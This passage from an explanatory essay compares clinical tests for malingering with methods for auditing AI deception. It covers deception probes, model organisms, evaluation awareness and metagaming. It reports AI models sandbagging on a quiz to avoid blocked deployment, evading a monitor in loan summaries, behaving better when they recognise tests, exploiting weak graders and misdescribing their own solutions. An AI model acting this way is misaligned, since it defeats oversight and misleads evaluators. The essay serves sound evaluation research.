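De Marchi and Balboni therefore sorted people by clinical history instead, and tried the same tests in both designs on 128 male prisoners in northern Italy. They used two over-reporting scales from the MMPI-2 (Fp and Fc), a nine-item scale (NIM) from another personality inventory, and the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS). The SIMS has 75 true-or-false items about odd or extreme symptoms of depression, psychosis, neurological illness, memory loss and low intelligence, and a person who reports too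 many of these symptoms fails. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* gives the example "When I can't remember something, hints do not help".

In the simulation study, De Marchi and Balboni randomly assigned 35 prisoners with no psychiatric history to answer like a psychiatric patient and 36 to answer honestly. The known-groups study used prisoners with a psychiatric diagnosis. The 35 "genuine patients" had received their diagnosis before prison and reported many symptoms on a standard checklist. The 22 "suspected malingerers" had received theirs only in prison and reported few symptoms.

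The results below are areas under the curve, or AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faker scores higher than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Simulation | Known groups |
|---|---|---|
| SIMS | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| NIM | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| MMPI-2 Fc | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MMPI-2 Fp | 0.77 | 0.40 |

All four tests worked on simulators, but none worked well on the real groups. De Marchi and Balboni conclude that the SIMS could still tell suspected malingerers from patients, but the evidence is weak. The SIMS's AUC is within one standard error of 0.5, which is chance level. A simple comparison of the two groups' average scores, 20.4 and 15.1, gives a p-value of about 0.10. The published analysis found a significant difference, but it also included the simulation groups, whose scores varied less.

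The labels may be as much to blame as the tests. Someone faking a mental illness would presumably report many symptoms on a checklist, yet the suspected malingerers had to report few. Some may have been honest people with a careless diagnosis, since De Marchi and Balboni acknowledge that such diagnoses are easy to get in prison. The prisoners also had nothing to gain from failing a research test. De Marchi and Balboni reply that malingering becomes a habit, but they don't test this.

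At the usual cut-off of 14, the SIMS flagged all of the simulators and 17% of the healthy prisoners who answered honestly, so a failed test had a likelihood ratio of 6. It flagged 77% of the suspected malingerers and 51% of the genuine patients, a ratio of 1.5. Comparing the simulators with the genuine patients gives a ratio of 1.9. Most of the drop from 6 to 1.5 therefore comes from replacing healthy people with patients in the honest group, and the rest comes from replacing simulators with suspected malingerers.

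### Honest patients who look like fakers

Early evidence for the SIMS had the same weakness. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* reports a sensitivity of 95.6% from a study of college students who either malingered on instruction or answered honestly. Healthy students have few symptoms to report, so the study mainly shows that the SIMS can tell people who report symptoms from people who don't. It is weaker evidence that the SIMS can tell malingerers from people who are ill, which is what a clinician has to do.

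The specificity of the SIMS varies widely depending on which honest group is tested. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* reports a specificity of about 65% and a sensitivity of about 91% across earlier studies. *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests* cites a study in which 12% of 120 neurological patients failed. But when Richard Rogers and colleagues tested psychiatric inpatients in 2014, 72% of the genuine patients failed, a specificity of 28%.

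Suppose that 250 of 1,000 psychiatric inpatients are feigning, a base rate of 25%, and that the SIMS flags all of them. It would also flag 540 of the 750 genuine patients. Of the 790 people flagged, 68% would be genuine. The table repeats this calculation for the other groups, with the same base rate and perfect sensitivity.

| Honest comparison group | SIMS cut-off | Specificity | Flagged people who are feigning |
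|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological patients | above 16 | 88% | 74% |
| Healthy prisoners | 14 or more | 83% | 67% |
| Various groups, earlier studies | above 16 | about 65% | 49% |
| Prisoners with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 14 or more | 49% | 39% |
| Psychiatric inpatients | above 14 | 28% | 32% |

In the last row, failing the test raises the probability of feigning only from 25% to 32%. A higher cut-off would wrongly flag fewer patients, but Rogers and colleagues found that it would have to be above 44 to give a very high specificity among these inpatients. The Italian simulators averaged 37.5, with a standard deviation of 8.8. If their scores followed a bell curve, only about a fifth of them would have exceeded 44.

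Rogers and colleagues also built a new scale from items that fewer than 10% of genuine patients but more than 25% of feigners had endorsed. This method builds the right comparison group, genuine patients, into the test's design, but researchers would still need to try the scale on different patients.

### Models told to deceive

A model that a researcher tells to lie or underperform corresponds to a clinical simulator. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the label for such a model is often uncertain, even though the researcher wrote the instruction. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and they think the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label.

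Role-play is one reason it can be hard to tell whether a model has lied. In one prompt from a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whose classified documents may not be safe, and the president asks if they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and racing pulse, as a novelist might. The benchmark would count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues think it looks more like fiction, and an actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience. When they asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often answered an AI safety researcher.

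Human simulators are also acting, but this matters less for a questionnaire, which uses only their answers. A probe relies on a model's internal activity, which may differ when the model is writing fiction.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually maintained this when questioned. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, a lie detector that didn't flag its claim to be Qwen would be correct.

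Some false answers may also be little more than reflexes. Smith and colleagues compare an opossum playing dead with a poker player bluffing. The opossum reacts to a threat, while the poker player acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. A researcher can test this by changing what the audience knows and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

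Researchers can also give a model a reason to deceive without telling it to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt gave the model a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, to make something up (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). In the spontaneous version, the prompt gave only an incentive to deceive. In one scenario, the model compiled a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines. A second model, GPT-4.1 Mini, judged whether each spontaneous answer was deceptive.

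Luikham then trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on both.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

Nearly all of the drop from 93.4% to 89.3% was in sensitivity. Probes trained on instructed deception missed about 18% of spontaneous deceptions, roughly twice as many as probes trained on spontaneous deception, which missed about 9%. Both kinds raised false alarms on about 4% of honest answers.

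The 89.3% is also the best result from several ways of training the probes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Luikham's main results use layer 35. In one run, Luikham compared five layers, and probes trained and tested on instructed deception scored 100% at all of them. When tested on spontaneous deception, the probes scored 87% at layer 35, 64% at layer 30, and 50%, the same as guessing, at layers 20 and 25. A researcher with only instructed examples would have seen five perfect scores and could not have known which layers to avoid.

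Probes trained on instructed deception failed to transfer to spontaneous deception when they also had to identify its type. They correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but over 99% of honest answers, so they presumably classed most of the deception as honest. Luikham trained these probes on a different part of the text from the probes that scored 89.3%, so the results are not directly comparable. Probes trained on spontaneous deception correctly identified all of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions.

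The two kinds of deception have something in common. Luikham found the direction in the model's internal activity that best separated honest from deceptive answers in each setting. The cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were identical, was about 0.5, compared with 0.011 by chance. Pushing the model away from the direction for instructed fabrication turned 97% of a small set of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions.

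Luikham's spontaneous examples combine features of both clinical designs. Much as in a known-groups study, the incentive comes from the scenario and a judge infers the label from the answer. But GPT-5 mini invented the scenarios, and the tested model may have treated them as exercises. Luikham also rated 120 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 85% for fabrication and 82% for omission, so some of the probes' apparent mistakes may be the judge's. The results come from a single model, but they are a good reason not to assume that a detector tested on instructed lies will work as well on other lies.

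### Models trained to deceive

Model organisms are like simulators who have had much deeper training. Their deception is trained into the model, not prompted, which removes the most obvious sign of role-play. Researchers can also train the model to resist questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues consider this essential because a model that confesses freely is trivial to detect and a poor approximation of one that is hiding something.

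The best argument for model organisms is that auditors have no confirmed natural case to test their methods on, no equivalent of a caught malingerer. Without model organisms, they couldn't estimate the sensitivity of their methods until such a case turned up, and they would have to find it with untested methods. Taylor and colleagues add that future models may be able to sandbag without first reasoning about it in writing. Training a model directly to underperform imitates this, though they think this approach probably gives too pessimistic a picture of today's models.

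In *Poser*, an early attempt to test detection methods, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) trained 36 small models to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always behaved well, and half misbehaved when they were unlikely to be caught. They paired each good model with each bad one, making 324 pairs. A detection method had to pick the bad model in each pair using only prompts on which both gave the same answer. One method, adding random noise to the models' internal activity, identified 98% of the bad models because the noise shifted their answers further towards misbehaviour than it shifted the good models' answers.

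Another method tested by Clymer and colleagues scored 100%. They looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that represented being safe from detection, and added it to expose the bad models. But subtracting the direction worked equally well, so adding it probably just acted as another form of noise. Without that control, they might have attributed the perfect score to the wrong cause.

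*Poser* now looks like a very easy test. An auditor normally has one suspect model, with no well-behaved partner to compare it with, and can't assume that half of all models are bad. The 324 pairs also came from only 36 models, so they were not independent trials. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that pairing made the task artificially easy and that models trained to fake good behaviour might differ from models that develop the behaviour naturally.

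Later work has shown one way they might differ. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, most of which researchers had made by training an existing model on a single subject. They fed random web text to each organism and to the original model, and measured the average difference in internal activity over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). Although the text was unrelated to the training, the difference revealed what the training was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An automated investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

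A hidden objective that arose during ordinary training might not leave such a clear trace, because ordinary training covers many subjects. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the behaviour they wanted to plant.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects detection. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's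 internal activity in words.

How easy a quirk was to find depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. The activation oracle led to the right answer 41% of the time on the organisms they had trained directly. The rate fell to 16% on fresh models trained on those organisms' outputs. It was 11% when the researchers built the quirk into the original developer's training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. Minder and colleagues had suggested mixing in unrelated data as a remedy, but this made little difference in four of eight comparisons, lowered the success rate in two and raised it in two.

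These results suggest that many model organisms are too easy to read, but poor training can also make them harder to read. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 organisms from the same collection using the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into likely next words. The logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Damage from training might therefore make a method look worse than it is. This is only a correlation, though, and the training method could have affected both the damage and the readability.

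Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an organism has kept its abilities and still writes naturally, as well as that it shows the planted behaviour. They also suggest blending its weights with those of the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

Setting *q* = 1 gives the fully trained organism, and *q* = 0 gives the original model. A value in between can repair much of the damage while keeping enough of the planted behaviour to be useful.

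More natural model organisms would still not establish what a model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary training shapes what a model does, and that researchers who try to train a belief into it must then check whether it has that belief, which returns them to the original problem. Cooney and colleagues partly address this by testing their models' beliefs. Direct training can also make detection easier or harder. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch than their model organisms because the reasoning is visible, or harder because it could adapt to the investigation.

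An auditor should therefore treat a method's sensitivity on model organisms as applying only to those organisms and the ways researchers made them. Success across many quirks and training methods is much stronger evidence than a high score on one collection, but it is still weak evidence about natural cases, which could differ from all the organisms in the same way.

Real incidents may eventually provide something like a known-groups study, but they are hard to label. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons, or may have just learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. Researchers could limit their labels to cases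 where the model's written reasoning includes a stated intention to deceive. But they would have no examples of unstated deception, and couldn't tell whether a detector works on it.

### An honest comparison group for models

An auditor also needs honest models to measure specificity, and an ordinary chatbot is a poor choice for the same reason as a healthy student. If every deceptive model in a study has had extra training and no honest one has, a detector can score perfectly by recognising the extra training. Researchers should give the honest models a similar amount of training, by the same method and on equally narrow data, but without giving them a hidden motive. If a detector flags these models too, it is responding to something other than deception.

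Some of the honest models should also look suspicious for innocent reasons, as psychiatric patients do on the SIMS. They might be genuinely weak at a task, refuse harmless requests or have odd habits of speech, like the harmless models in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues required each harmless model to score no more than five percentage points below the model it came from, so that none had a serious loss of ability.

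The group would have to be much larger than the three in that game. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent honest models, the highest false alarm rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 models, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. The models should come from several developers, since variants of one Llama model would not be independent.

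Nobody can prove that the models in such a group are honest, but a few wrong labels would have little effect on the measured specificity. If 1% of the models had a hidden objective, correctly flagging them would lower a detector's measured specificity by at most one percentage point. Wrong labels matter far more in the deceptive group, where a few dozen models that aren't deceiving anyone could make up most of the sample.

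## Testing evaluees who know about the test

The accuracy of a check depends on how much evaluees know about it. Results from simulators who have never heard of validity tests poorly predict the results of claimants who have read about them or been briefed by a lawyer. Psychologists call such briefing "coaching" and have measured how much it helps evaluees avoid detection. AI models acquire similar knowledge without deliberate coaching, and some can recognise a test while taking it.

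### What coached simulators do differently

Coaching can cover the illness or the test. Someone who learns the symptoms of a brain injury can tell a more convincing story, and if they also learn how clinicians detect faking, they can try to avoid being caught. Researchers therefore usually compare simulators who get no information, those who learn only the symptoms, and those who learn both the symptoms and the detection methods.

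*The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, a German study from 2008, did this with 156 participants. Of these, 33 were patients with head injuries, none of them in a lawsuit, and another 33 were healthy people who did their best. The remaining 90 were healthy people faking a brain injury. A week before the test, each of the 90 received an envelope with a story to imagine: a car accident, followed by a lawsuit that would pay more if the examiner believed they had brain damage. For 29 of them, that was all. Another 30 also got a list of typical symptoms, such as headaches and trouble concentrating. The last 31 got the story, the symptoms and three pieces of advice:

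- Tests that look easy probably are easy, even for people with brain injuries.
- Perform about equally well on every test.
- Don't do too badly, because most injured people can answer at least some questions.

The main test was forced-choice and, like the TOMM, much easier than it looks. In each of 100 trials, participants saw a simple line drawing and chose which of two complicated drawings contained it. The patients averaged 97.8 correct answers. Simulators with no information averaged 88.1, those who knew the symptoms averaged 85.1, and those who also had the advice averaged 93.7.

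The first two groups of simulators did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. The table gives the results for three cut-offs.

| Score needed to pass | Patients who passed | Simulators without test advice who failed | Simulators with test advice who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 100% | 28.8% | 9.7% |
| 95 | 90% | 62.7% | 42% |
| 98 | 73% | 88.1% | 67.7% |

Knowing the symptoms didn't help at all on this test, but the advice helped a good deal. The size of the effect is uncertain because the advised group had only 31 people. The 95% confidence interval for the drop from 62.7% to 42% runs from about zero to 42 percentage points, although the difference in average scores was statistically significant.

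The pattern makes sense because people fail the test when they overestimate how hard the test is for someone with a brain injury. The first piece of advice corrects that mistake directly, while a list of symptoms that includes memory problems doesn't correct it and may encourage it. Knowing the symptoms should matter more on questionnaires such as the SIMS, where a faker has to tell real symptoms from absurd ones.

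Combining tests made coached simulators harder to catch. The researchers averaged the main test with two other memory tests, using a cut-off that 90% of patients passed. This caught 49.2% of the uncoached simulators but only 6.7% of the coached ones, while the main test alone caught 42% of the coached ones. The other two tests are hard for people with real injuries, so a simulator who did moderately badly on them looked like a patient.

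A response-time limit of 633 milliseconds caught 79.7% of simulators without advice and 83.9% of those with it, but it would probably also wrongly flag nine in ten patients. The study reports that 90% of patients passed, but that column probably lists the patients who failed. Patients took 870 milliseconds on average, so most of them must have exceeded the limit. The reported share who passed also falls as the limit becomes more generous, which is impossible.

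The simulators were mostly students who earned course credit and had no money at stake. A claimant with a real lawsuit has more reason to prepare and may get much better advice than the three sentences the study provided in an envelope, so the results could easily understate what coaching can do.

### What a pass is worth after coaching

Coaching mainly makes a pass less reassuring. In a group where 10% are feigning, someone who passes an average performance validity test (sensitivity 0.69, specificity 0.90) has a 3.7% chance of being a feigner. If coaching cuts the sensitivity to 0.30, that chance rises to about 8%, close to the original 10%. A failure also becomes weaker evidence, because the probability of feigning after a failure drops from 43% to 25%.

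The effect is smaller with the sensitivities from the German study. The chance that an evaluee who passes is feigning would then be 4.4% without test advice and 6.7% with it.

Clinicians rarely know who has been coached, so the German researchers calculated their predictive values from all 90 simulators together. This is sensible, but it assumes that about a third of real feigners have had advice about the tests, as in the study. If half had been advised, and advice cut sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.30, the average sensitivity would be about 0.50, and someone who passed would still have a 5.9% chance of feigning. Coaching honest patients should do little harm by comparison, because they already intend to do their best.

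### Lawyers and test security

In a survey published in 1995, 48% of American lawyers thought they should give clients information about psychological tests. The German study also cites later research in which lawyers in brain injury cases regularly did so. Claimants can find similar information online, and a chatbot that draws on the published research on validity tests could presumably adapt such advice to a claimant's own case.

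Psychologists try to limit the damage through test security, which means keeping questions and scoring rules from the public. This can protect a particular test, but it does much less to protect the idea behind it, because the advice in the German study didn't name any test or reveal any questions. "Tests that look easy probably are easy" would still be good advice if a clinician replaced every drawing in a forced-choice test.

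Another approach is to use a test that is hard to fake even for someone who knows how it works. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*, proposed a simple reaction-time test in which people press a button each of the 100 times a bullseye appears. The researchers tested 48 healthy adults in three weekly sessions, then asked them to malinger in a fourth. Average reaction time rose from about 230 milliseconds to 453. A cut-off of three standard deviations above normal caught 83% of the malingering sessions and flagged no one who was trying to do well.

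Woods and colleagues argue that even an expert who knew the cut-off could not fake an impairment convincingly, because it would take very precise control of reaction times. By a rough calculation from their norms, a malingerer would have to average between about 290 and 340 milliseconds to look impaired without going over the cut-off. That range is narrow, but five of the 48 participants landed in it. Someone who knew the target and practised at home with a timer might do better, so the claim needs a test with coached participants. Still, a check based on the limits of people's physical control should hold up better than one that relies on secrecy.

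### How models learn about tests

Models can learn about tests from what they read. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the answers leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where a model may find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The clinical equivalent would be a claimant who recognises the TOMM halfway through and finds the answer sheet.

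Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to think about its grader. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Thinking about what the grader rewards can raise the score, so training can reinforce that thinking. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), part of a collaboration with Apollo Research, uses the term metagaming for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, when that is not part of the scenario it has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge that their characters don't have.

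The researchers examined a part of OpenAI's o3 training that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training had not included alignment scenarios. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. It also rose in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

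In one version of a scenario, the model learned that scoring above a threshold on a quiz would block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. Because the two versions were nearly identical, this suggests that the model was doing more than recognising a familiar style of prompt.

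But its reasoning was often confused. The model used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. It began to write about "watchers" and a "scoreboard", and the researchers had to read many transcripts to establish that these words referred to oversight. It also mentioned Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, more often than OpenAI, apparently as a label for almost anything to do with safety tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, adds that this model regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. It also often said that it remembered a task from before.

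More recent models reason about training in greater detail. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) cites an Apollo Research finding that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training could affect its later behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 has reasoned about how a specific training algorithm reinforces some behaviours over others.

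The scenario can also reveal that it is a test. A model may notice that a company exists only in the prompt, or that someone has left a tempting file in an obvious place. A claimant who sees a forensic psychologist knows that it is an assessment, but not which parts are meant to catch faking. A model may also have to work out whether it is being assessed at all.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

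A model that notices a test might still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out, researchers have to change what the model thinks about the situation and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning in a 2025 study of training against scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that developers don't want. They took transcripts in which a model had reasoned that it might be in a test, removed that reasoning, and let the model continue. Covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule, increased. They then inserted test-aware reasoning from other transcripts into ones that had none, and covert behaviour decreased. Hobbhahn calls the change clear and statistically meaningful, but says that awareness of the test did not explain all of the good behaviour. One possible reason is that deleting a written thought may not remove whatever produced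 it.

Anthropic found something similar by altering the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model was less likely to mention that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Hobbhahn thinks questions about cause and effect remain, including whether suppressing these features also affects other things, such as the model's general caution about suspicious requests.

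Both results suggest that tests make models look better than they are, but a newer comparison found the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations.

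The likely explanation is that models misjudge a test's purpose. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of it. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a restriction it would respect in ordinary work. Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling the agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the test's real objective, or a false one, changed performance substantially, in opposite directions.

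This loosely resembles the coaching result, in which simulators gained little from general knowledge of brain injury but a lot from knowing what the examiner was looking for. The experiment is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective affects its test scores. It is weaker evidence that this effect explains the gap between tests and real use, because six models are very few for a correlation and someone has to judge which real situations are comparable to a test. The gap could be partly due to tests containing harder decisions than ordinary work does.

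*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

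This seems to conflict with the finding that simply mentioning evaluation changes little. But the added line also says that the benchmark measures behaviour, which nearly names the objective. The models also differed, and the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 shows how much the choice of model can matter.

peralice stresses that the result is tentative. It took a couple of days' work and covers one scenario, chosen because an earlier experiment had found the most telling change there, so it may exaggerate the effect. But other observations in the same post point the same way. On a wider set of scenarios designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it exploited accidental flaws in a task from an ordinary coding benchmark. It also misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those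 in its code. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to recognisable traps.

### Correcting a result for test awareness

If auditors knew how often a model recognised a test and how it behaved when it did, they could correct for it. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r*<sub>1</sub> its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *r*<sub>0</sub> its rate in the others. The rate that the auditor observes is

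$$m = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model recognises 43% of tests, and cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. The auditor would see it cheat about 22% of the time. If it never suspected a test in real use, it would cheat 34% of the time there.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes results from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

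An auditor can estimate from these figures roughly how often awareness matters, but not what effect it has. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub> in the equation remain unknown. Comparing the transcripts in which the model recognised the test with the others would provide a rough first estimate. It would be rough because the scenarios that a model recognises are probably more artificial, and may tempt it more or less than the others do.

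The 43% figure is also somewhat encouraging, because a model may recognise one scenario and miss the next, whereas a coached claimant takes the advice into every test. If awareness had an independent 43% chance of influencing each scenario, it would influence all of five scenarios only 1.5% of the time. Real scenarios are not independent, since the same team often writes them in the same style, so an auditor would benefit from using scenarios written by different people.

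Models may also be aware of tests more often than they mention it. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of transcripts if a model mentions the test in 20%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the first model in which Apollo Research noticed such unprompted remarks, made them in only 1% or 2% of cases. The remarks alone don't show how often it had the same suspicion without writing it down.

### Training can hide the evidence

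Training models to stop thinking about tests may only teach them to stop writing those thoughts down.

In the anti-scheming study, some of the training intended to make models behave better at least doubled how often they showed awareness of being tested. The researchers had removed examples that mentioned tests from the first stage of training to prevent this, but awareness still increased later, even though the training run was short. Hobbhahn takes this as a sign that awareness will emerge at any company that trains modern models with reinforcement learning, rather than being one company's mistake. If a model misbehaves less after training but thinks about tests more, some of the improvement may appear only in tests.

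OpenAI's work on metagaming found that its frequency changed differently in three scenarios between the end of o3's ability training and its release, a period that included safety training. In a scenario with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In the quiz where a high score would block deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

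The last result looks excellent, but the model may have learned either to be honest for the right reasons or to recognise what the test rewards without saying so. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations. It also warns that training against metagaming, by penalising signs of it in either the model's written reasoning or its internal activity, could make the model better at avoiding detection.

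If a psychologist scolded claimants for admitting that they had read about the TOMM, fewer would admit it, but just as many would have read about it. The psychologist would also lose useful information. An AI system's written reasoning is currently one of auditors' best sources of information, which is a good reason to leave it alone even when it contains things that developers would prefer not to see.

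Researchers have also found that models briefed against an audit can mislead the auditors.

### Secrecy, realism and new tests

AI developers could adopt a form of test security. Cam proposes that they remove details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Other researchers could still read and criticise a paper that was kept out of the training data. Psychologists don't have this option, because they can't stop a claimant from reading a journal and so must keep a test from everyone to protect it.

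The proposal still rests mostly on argument. Cam is confident that filtering would be somewhat useful but says that the reasons rely heavily on intuition, and the research group Geodesic is running experiments to check. Filtering would not affect what a model learns from being graded, and o3 became more aware of alignment tests without being trained on them. Filtering also stops working once a model can search the web, as the BrowseComp cases show. It might therefore make a model worse at identifying a particular test, or at predicting how an auditor would score it, without making the model less likely to suspect that it is being tested.

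Making tests more realistic addresses that suspicion directly, but it takes a lot of work. At Apollo Research, convincing the model that a scenario is real has become a separate stage of building a test. An accurate scenario can still fail to convince a model, because models have false beliefs about the world, and some are confused about the date. In one case, researchers wanted to tell OpenAI's o4-mini about its successor, but the model would not believe that anything called o4 or o5 existed and maintained that the next model had to be GPT-5. The researchers had to rewrite the scenario to match what the model found plausible.

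Evaluators also have trouble knowing when a test is realistic enough. If a model stops mentioning tests, it may believe the new scenario, or it may have stopped writing down its suspicions. One solution is to build tests from real use instead of imitating it. OpenAI already draws many of its tests from real traffic, and simulating deployment with real conversations extends the same idea. Evidence on Fable 5.2 supports this approach, since the model mostly avoided purpose-built traps but exploited accidental flaws in a real benchmark.

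A model can suspect a test even in real traffic. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns. The rates in artificial scenarios are much higher, although they count whole samples rather than single turns. Good behaviour caused by a mistaken suspicion would disappear if the model became better at telling tests from real use.

Writing new tests for each audit prevents a model from remembering the answers or recognising a published scenario. But new scenarios, like new drawings in a forced-choice test, offer little protection against an evaluee that understands the general idea of the test. An auditor who writes a new scenario also has no record of how often harmless models fail it. Auditors could partly solve this second problem by writing a large pool of scenarios together, trying a random selection on models that they believe to be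 harmless, and keeping the rest secret until the audit. They could then use the results to estimate the false alarm rate for the whole pool.

Unlike clinicians, auditors can also change a model's internal activity so that it stops treating the situation as a test. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to behave differently under evaluation. They then made it behave in tests as it would in deployment by using activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activity as it runs. They derived the pattern from the model as it was before this training, so the method didn't depend on having seen the behaviour they wanted to expose. But this model was deliberately trained to recognise tests, and one that learned to do so during ordinary development might do it in a more complicated way.

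None of these remedies is reliable enough to use without checking whether it worked. Auditors can check easily by running each scenario twice, once as it stands and once with an added line that states what the test measures. A large difference, like the drop from 34% to 7%, shows that the model behaves better when it knows the objective, so the auditor should give little weight to any result from a scenario the model might have recognised. A small difference is harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 cheated in more than half of its runs either way, so the added line made little difference. But a model that never cheats in either version may be honest, or it may have recognised the test both times.

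## Gathering evidence the evaluee does not supply on request

An evaluee who understands a test can prepare for it, but has much less control over a ten-year-old hospital record or what a neighbour saw last week. Clinicians call such records and observations collateral evidence, meaning information about a person that doesn't come from their own answers or test scores. AI auditors can look for such evidence in a model's behaviour in ordinary use, its internal activity and the record of its training.

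### Records, informants and daily life

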